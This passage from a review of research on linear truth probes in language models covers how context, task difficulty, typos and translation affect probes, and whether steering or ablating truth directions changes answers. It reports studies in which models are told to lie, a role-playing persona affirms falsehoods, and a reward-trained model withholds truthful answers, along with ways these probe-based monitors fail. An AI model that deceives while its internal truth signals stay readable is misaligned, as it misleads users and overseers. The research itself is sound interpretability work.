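A value of 0 is ideal, and 1 means the irrelevant premise moved the score as much as the relevant one. The irrelevant premises were either real sentences that don't support the answer or strings of random characters. The table shows two logistic probes from layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and the model's own choice between the words "correct" and "incorrect".

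| Source of the verdict | Accuracy with relevant premises | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without premises | 92% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Probe trained with premises | 95% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| The model's own answer | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The probe trained without premises responded appropriately to relevant ones, giving an average probability of 0.75 to answers they support and 0.25 to answers they contradict. But random characters moved its score almost as far. Training with premises roughly halved that effect, so the probe is partly responsible. Random characters changed the model's own answers just as easily, which suggests that the model is responsible for the rest. Schouten and colleagues can't fully separate the two causes, but they note that several kinds of probe had the same weakness.

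At every layer, any probe that did better than chance was affected by the premises. The direction therefore reflects the content of the prompt as well as what the model learned in training. In a second experiment, the researchers shifted the activations of a premise towards "false", and the probability of the statements it supports fell by up to about ten percentage points.

In OLMo-7B, an open model, whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect affected the later layers much more after the model was trained to follow instructions. Schouten and colleagues take this as a sign that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. That could be a problem when a user states something false.

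The effect of context also depends on the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared the truth vectors for the same statements with and without context in four models. The vectors were roughly orthogonal in the early layers and more similar in the middle ones. A direction learned from isolated statements is therefore more likely to carry over to longer text if it comes from the middle layers.

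### From one fact to counting and arithmetic

To vary only the difficulty, Poulis and colleagues built six tasks from the same facts about cities, along with three arithmetic tasks. The last column shows roughly where in the network a probe trained on each task is most accurate.

| Task | Example | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle |
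| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late |
| Counting in two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
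| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | late |

At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of about 1.0 on its own task but only 0.57 on five-city counting. A probe trained on five-city counting reached 0.82 on that task. The activations therefore contain much information about the longer lists, most of which the two-city probe misses. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. The probe may have learned the result of that check.

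The 0.82 needs a separate explanation because this probe was trained on the right task. When the researchers tried lists of two to five cities, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and hardly changed with four or five. The facts are as easy as before, so the need to count probably causes the drop. The model may not have finished counting when the probe reads the activation, or it may store the count in a way that a linear probe can't read. The training set may also be too small, since 1,400 examples are few for a probe with 4,096 weights, so more examples might raise the 0.82 somewhat.

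In arithmetic, a probe trained on one-operation problems did well on those, worse on two operations and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. The answers are hard to judge by estimation because the false ones differ from the true ones by at most 10. For example, an estimate of about 4,000 for 87 × 46 is too rough to show whether the answer is 4,002 or 4,007.

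For the hardest sums, a probe trained on the task itself also did poorly under some prompts, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for "Is the following correct?". This looks more like missing information than a badly trained probe. Confirming it would require checking whether the models can judge these sums when asked, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers. The harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the decline.

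The same boundary appeared in all four models tested, which were Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be able to count a short list without writing anything down, and models that reason step by step can count in text, so for both the boundary could lie at much harder tasks.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed only the surface of the text. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: the statements by Azaria and Mitchell, TruthfulQA, the science questions of OpenBookQA, and MMLU. They altered each dataset in five ways:

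- one to five typos per statement
- stray punctuation marks, up to one every five characters
- an unusual word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
- negation, with the labels reversed to match
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

They trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on the same version. A drop in accuracy therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations, not that the probe failed to transfer.

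Typos and changes to punctuation or word order lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to how unfamiliar they made the text. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by the model's perplexity and fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A slope of 0 means accuracy doesn't change, and a more negative slope means it falls faster. The table gives the slopes for non-linear probes on five of the models.

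| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

On the original text, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. As the text was changed, their accuracy fell about four times as fast on MMLU as on simple statements. It also fell on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, so a correct answer on a benchmark doesn't mean that the model represents the fact robustly.

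The slopes can be used to rank the cases, but not to work out the accuracy after a given number of typos. The paper calls them standardised, yet several are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. If the slopes depend on each model's range of perplexity, the largest Llama model may look worse than it is. Altering the text probably raises a large model's perplexity less, and the same loss of accuracy over a smaller range gives a steeper line.

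A slope near zero also does not prove that a model is robust. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The linear probes for Gemma 3 4B had slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that they never worked.

Negation did not reduce the accuracy of the retrained probes. The failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore came from their probes, not from the models. The activations separate true and false negated statements well, but a probe must be trained on negated examples to find the separation.

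By contrast, translating the sentences into French and Spanish hardly changed their perplexity but considerably lowered the probes' accuracy. Probes can therefore fail even on text that is familiar to the model, and a fact that a model represents clearly in English may be much less clear in another language. Errors by the translation program could explain part of the drop.

Even retrained probes may read the wrong layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for all altered versions. If a model needs more layers to make sense of misspelled or translated text, the information may appear only after the layer the probe reads. Choosing the layer again for each version would show how much of the decline is a real loss of information.

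## Does the model use the direction that a probe finds?

A model can encode whether an answer is true without using that information to produce the answer. Shifting activations along a truthfulness direction can change a model's output. But when researchers remove such a direction, most outputs stay the same, so the direction seems to be at most one of several influences on the answer.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

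The model may not use the direction that a probe finds, in part because the signal may appear too late. ITI's probes read the last token of a finished answer, and a signal that appears only at that point can't have influenced the model's choice of words.

The signal can also help a model predict text, even if the model doesn't use the signal when it answers a question. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised the facts. Later it learned to separate true from false linearly, because this helped it predict the text that followed. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account.

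To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the model's activations or remove it from them, and check whether the output changes. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, which are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model answers "true" when a is positive, regardless of b. A probe on either entry classifies every statement correctly. For a false statement, adding 2 to a changes it from −1 to 1 and flips the answer, but adding 2 to b doesn't affect the answer.

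Removing a direction can leave a model's answers unchanged even when the model uses that direction. For example, a model might have two directions whose values, a and b, are always both 1 or both −1, and answer by the sign of a + b. Setting a to 0 would not change any answer, because b alone has the same sign as the original sum.

Adding a direction can produce the opposite mistake, making it look as if the model uses a direction that it normally ignores. Suppose a third entry, c, is 0 in all ordinary text, and the model answers "true" when a + b + c is positive. Raising c to 5 makes the model answer "true" every time, although c doesn't affect its normal answers. Adding a direction tests only whether the later layers respond to it. Testing whether the normal output depends on the direction requires removing it.

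### The early case for a causal direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark first located the activations that affect a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for a label. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the true run into the false one, one token and one layer at a time, a technique called patching. If a copied activation makes "TRUE" more likely, it contains information that affects the verdict.

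Three groups of activations had a clear effect. The group at the city's name probably encodes which city it is, and the group at the end of the prompt encodes the label the model is about to output. The third group is at the statement's last word and full stop. The model has processed the whole statement by then, so Marks and Tegmark suspected that these activations encode whether the statement is true.

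They tested this by shifting that group along directions learned from other statements while the model labelled statements about Spanish words. They scaled each vector so that adding it would make its own probe score the average false statement the same as the average true one. This is a far smaller shift than the 15 to 20 standard deviations that ITI needed. The scaling also makes the probe-weight vector shorter than the mean-difference vector whenever their directions differ, which may partly explain why the probe-weight vector has a weaker effect.

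The effect of adding a vector to false statements is

effect = (D′ − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) and D′ is its value for false statements after the edit. If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an edit that raises false statements to 0.56 has an effect of 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. The table shows the effects of mean-difference vectors, with the reverse test subtracting the vector from true statements.

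| Vector learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A vector learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's true/false judgments of statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to something that statements on the two subjects share.

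A direction's accuracy as a probe doesn't determine how well it steers. Including "smaller than" statements in the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of adding the vector from 0.71 to 0.26. The vector from likely text classified some datasets worse than chance but steered well. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the statements used for steering. In the negated versions, true statements are mostly the less likely ones (a correlation of −0.89), so steering on those would better separate the effects of truth and likelihood.

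These experiments add and subtract vectors, so they don't test whether the model depends on the direction. The model's task is also to judge a supplied statement. The paper excludes question answering from its definition of truth, and a model could use a truth signal to judge statements without using it to write answers. Schouten and colleagues conclude from their experiment with shifted premises that such directions are among the causes that operate when a model reasons from its context.

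### Steering on factual questions

Ying and colleagues tested whether truthfulness directions affect which answer a model prefers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type from another question, such as one person's name with another's. For each pair, they measured

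diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering at layer 15. They compared 14 directions that each work for one kind of truth with a general direction that works for all of them.

The domain-specific directions raised diff by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Diff is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's, so a gain of 0.05 multiplies that ratio by about 1.05. A correct answer that was twice as probable as the wrong one becomes 2.1 times as probable. The general direction multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. Steering with random directions of the same size would show whether changes this small are specific to the truthfulness directions.

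The effects were smallest where a correction was needed. They were close to zero in the tenth of the questions where the model gave the correct answer the lowest probability relative to the wrong one, and in most of these the wrong answer was more probable. In the tenth where the correct answer had the largest advantage, the specific directions raised diff by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. If a wrong answer is twice as probable as the correct one, an edit has to raise diff by log 2, or 0.69, to reverse the order, which is about 14 times the average gain.

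Steering of this kind makes a model more confident in answers it already prefers, so it doesn't correct hallucinations. The improvement came entirely from making the wrong answer less probable, and the correct answer's probability didn't change. When the model writes freely, that probability could shift to another wrong answer. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest, and a stronger edit might do more.

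The general direction may have done harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which SimpleQA doesn't test. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The general direction may still be useful for monitoring, since it detects many kinds of falsehood, but it is a poor choice for steering factual answers.

### Removing the truth axis

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to give the wrong answer when labelling statements "True" or "False". The truth axis that Bürger and colleagues had identified still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this axis at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the labels, so the model seems to depend on it only to some extent.

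To find out which parts of the axis matter, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each one aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. The two lists shared only about 12% of their top features. They then removed sets of 16 features and measured how many labels changed and how far the probe's score moved, relative to its original size.

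| Features removed | Labels changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but changed half as many labels. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Removing features chosen partly for their activity changed almost as many labels as removing the whole axis. The random features are a weak control because most are probably inactive on any given statement.

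Removing features didn't make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Of the model's labels, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and four changed from "False" to "True". Part of the imbalance is because the model initially labelled 710 of the statements "True", but "True" labels were also more likely to change (12%, compared with 4% of "False" labels).

The removal method may have added to this bias. Suppose true statements average 5 along a direction and false ones average 3. Setting every activation to 0 removes the difference, but it also moves every statement below even the false average. Setting them all to 4, the midpoint, would remove the difference without favoring either side.

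Two other studies found smaller effects. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing a probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where Minerva-7B had suppressed it. It changed the output in only three cases, the same number as removing the direction for an unrelated word. Removing the direction for the particular false word restored the true answer in 11 of the 25. In these prompts, the error depended more on a signal for one wrong word than on a general signal for falsehood.

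*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model trained with rewards along a direction that perfectly separated true from false. The model gave no truthful answers in the context of a rival before steering, and it still gave none in 1,000 trials at each of four steering strengths. The added vectors were at most 8.6% as long as a typical activation, and the model started so far from answering truthfully that a small effect might not have shown up in its answers.

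### A scholar from 1500

A model playing a role may make false statements that a probe on its activations classifies as true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the change in the probe's scores explains the false answers. When Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models played a European scholar living in 1500, they affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the role. The probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

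Removing the truthfulness directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona raised agreement from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave agreement at about 57%. Most of the effect must therefore depend on something other than these directions. The persona may change the probe's reading and the answer separately.

A probe placed where the model gives its answer showed the same gap between prediction and influence. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and in tests with low-rank adapters.

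Ghosh's result comes from a single-author post on the forum LessWrong that covers only linear probes. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. The removal may also have been incomplete. Ying and colleagues removed one general truthfulness direction and still found others at right angles to it, so a model could still use truth information after losing the directions that a few probes found.

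Another forum post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a useful control for such tests. It takes statements that are false today and compares those believed in the persona's era with others on the same topics that the persona should reject. A model that just answers "true" more often would affirm both kinds, while a model that has taken on the persona's views would affirm only the first.

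### One edit with opposite effects

The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included prompts that declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the direction would not simply follow the answer the prompt called for.

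They then replayed conversations in which the assistant claimed to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. For questions about the conversation's topic, the direction's readings reversed, so factual answers scored as less factual than false ones. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the subject.

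Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model before it answered. The same edit could change its answers in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. They caution that this doesn't test whether the probe's reversed readings caused the answers, because they steered at different tokens from the ones the probe read. But it shows that an edit calibrated on single questions may have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation.

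### Why a successful edit doesn't identify its direction

Even if adding a vector makes answers more truthful, the vector may not represent truth. Hewitt (2026) shows why in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is to write with a negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

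This can happen because the later layers don't respond to an edit in proportion to its size. Let s be the distance that an edit moves an activation along one direction, and suppose that a later layer computes two numbers from it:

A = ReLU(s − 1) − 2ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)  
B = ReLU(s − 4) − 2ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6).

At a strength of s = 2, A is 1 and B is 0. At s = 5, A is 0 and B is 1. If A makes the text gloomy and B makes it truthful, the same vector produces gloomy text at s = 2 and truthful text at s = 5. A researcher who tried only s = 5 could easily mistake the vector for a truthfulness direction.

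One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a mean-difference vector comes from real activations and may behave more simply. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is not clearly more natural than a trained vector, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. Hewitt also accepts that models may use some directions in a simple, linear way. The experiments show that misleading vectors exist, but not how common they are among the vectors that researchers compute from true and false answers.

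In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined vectors from four steering methods for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector represents its concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should reveal the feature for that concept. That feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Some of these failures could come from the autoencoder, which may split a concept across several features or label them badly.

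### What the successful edits leave open

Some edits change which answers a model prefers. In TruthX, adding δ raises MC1 and adding −δ lowers it, while random directions have almost no effect. The later layers therefore respond to something along δ, but that could be several things.

On the most favourable reading, the model uses a truth signal as one input among several. The patching experiment and the 18% of labels that changed without the truth axis directly support this for cases where the model judges statements it is given. The evidence is weaker for answers the model writes itself. Tiwari and colleagues told their model to lie and Ghosh gave the models a role, so neither study shows whether removing the direction would cause more false answers to ordinary questions. The evidence is stronger for known-unknown directions. When Ferrando and colleagues removed such a direction from the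 weights, the model refused much less often, so it normally relies on that direction when it declines to answer.

The direction that a probe finds may represent something that usually accompanies truth, such as likelihood, caution or the role the model is playing, rather than truth itself. Steering with a vector derived from likely text changed the model's true-or-false verdicts, even though the vector was not a good truth probe. TruthX's negative edit, which is meant to make answers less truthful, often produced jokes. Steering along such a direction can improve answers on TruthfulQA but fail when caution or likelihood no longer accompanies truth.

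It is also possible that the model normally uses the signal to predict what kind of text comes next, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account suggests. Adding the direction would then make the model treat the context as accurate writing and continue in the same way. This could correct a superstition, because accurate writers tend to reject superstitions.

Finally, a strong edit may push activations so far that later layers respond in ways they never do on ordinary text. This is more plausible for ITI's very large shifts than for Marks and Tegmark's much shorter vectors.
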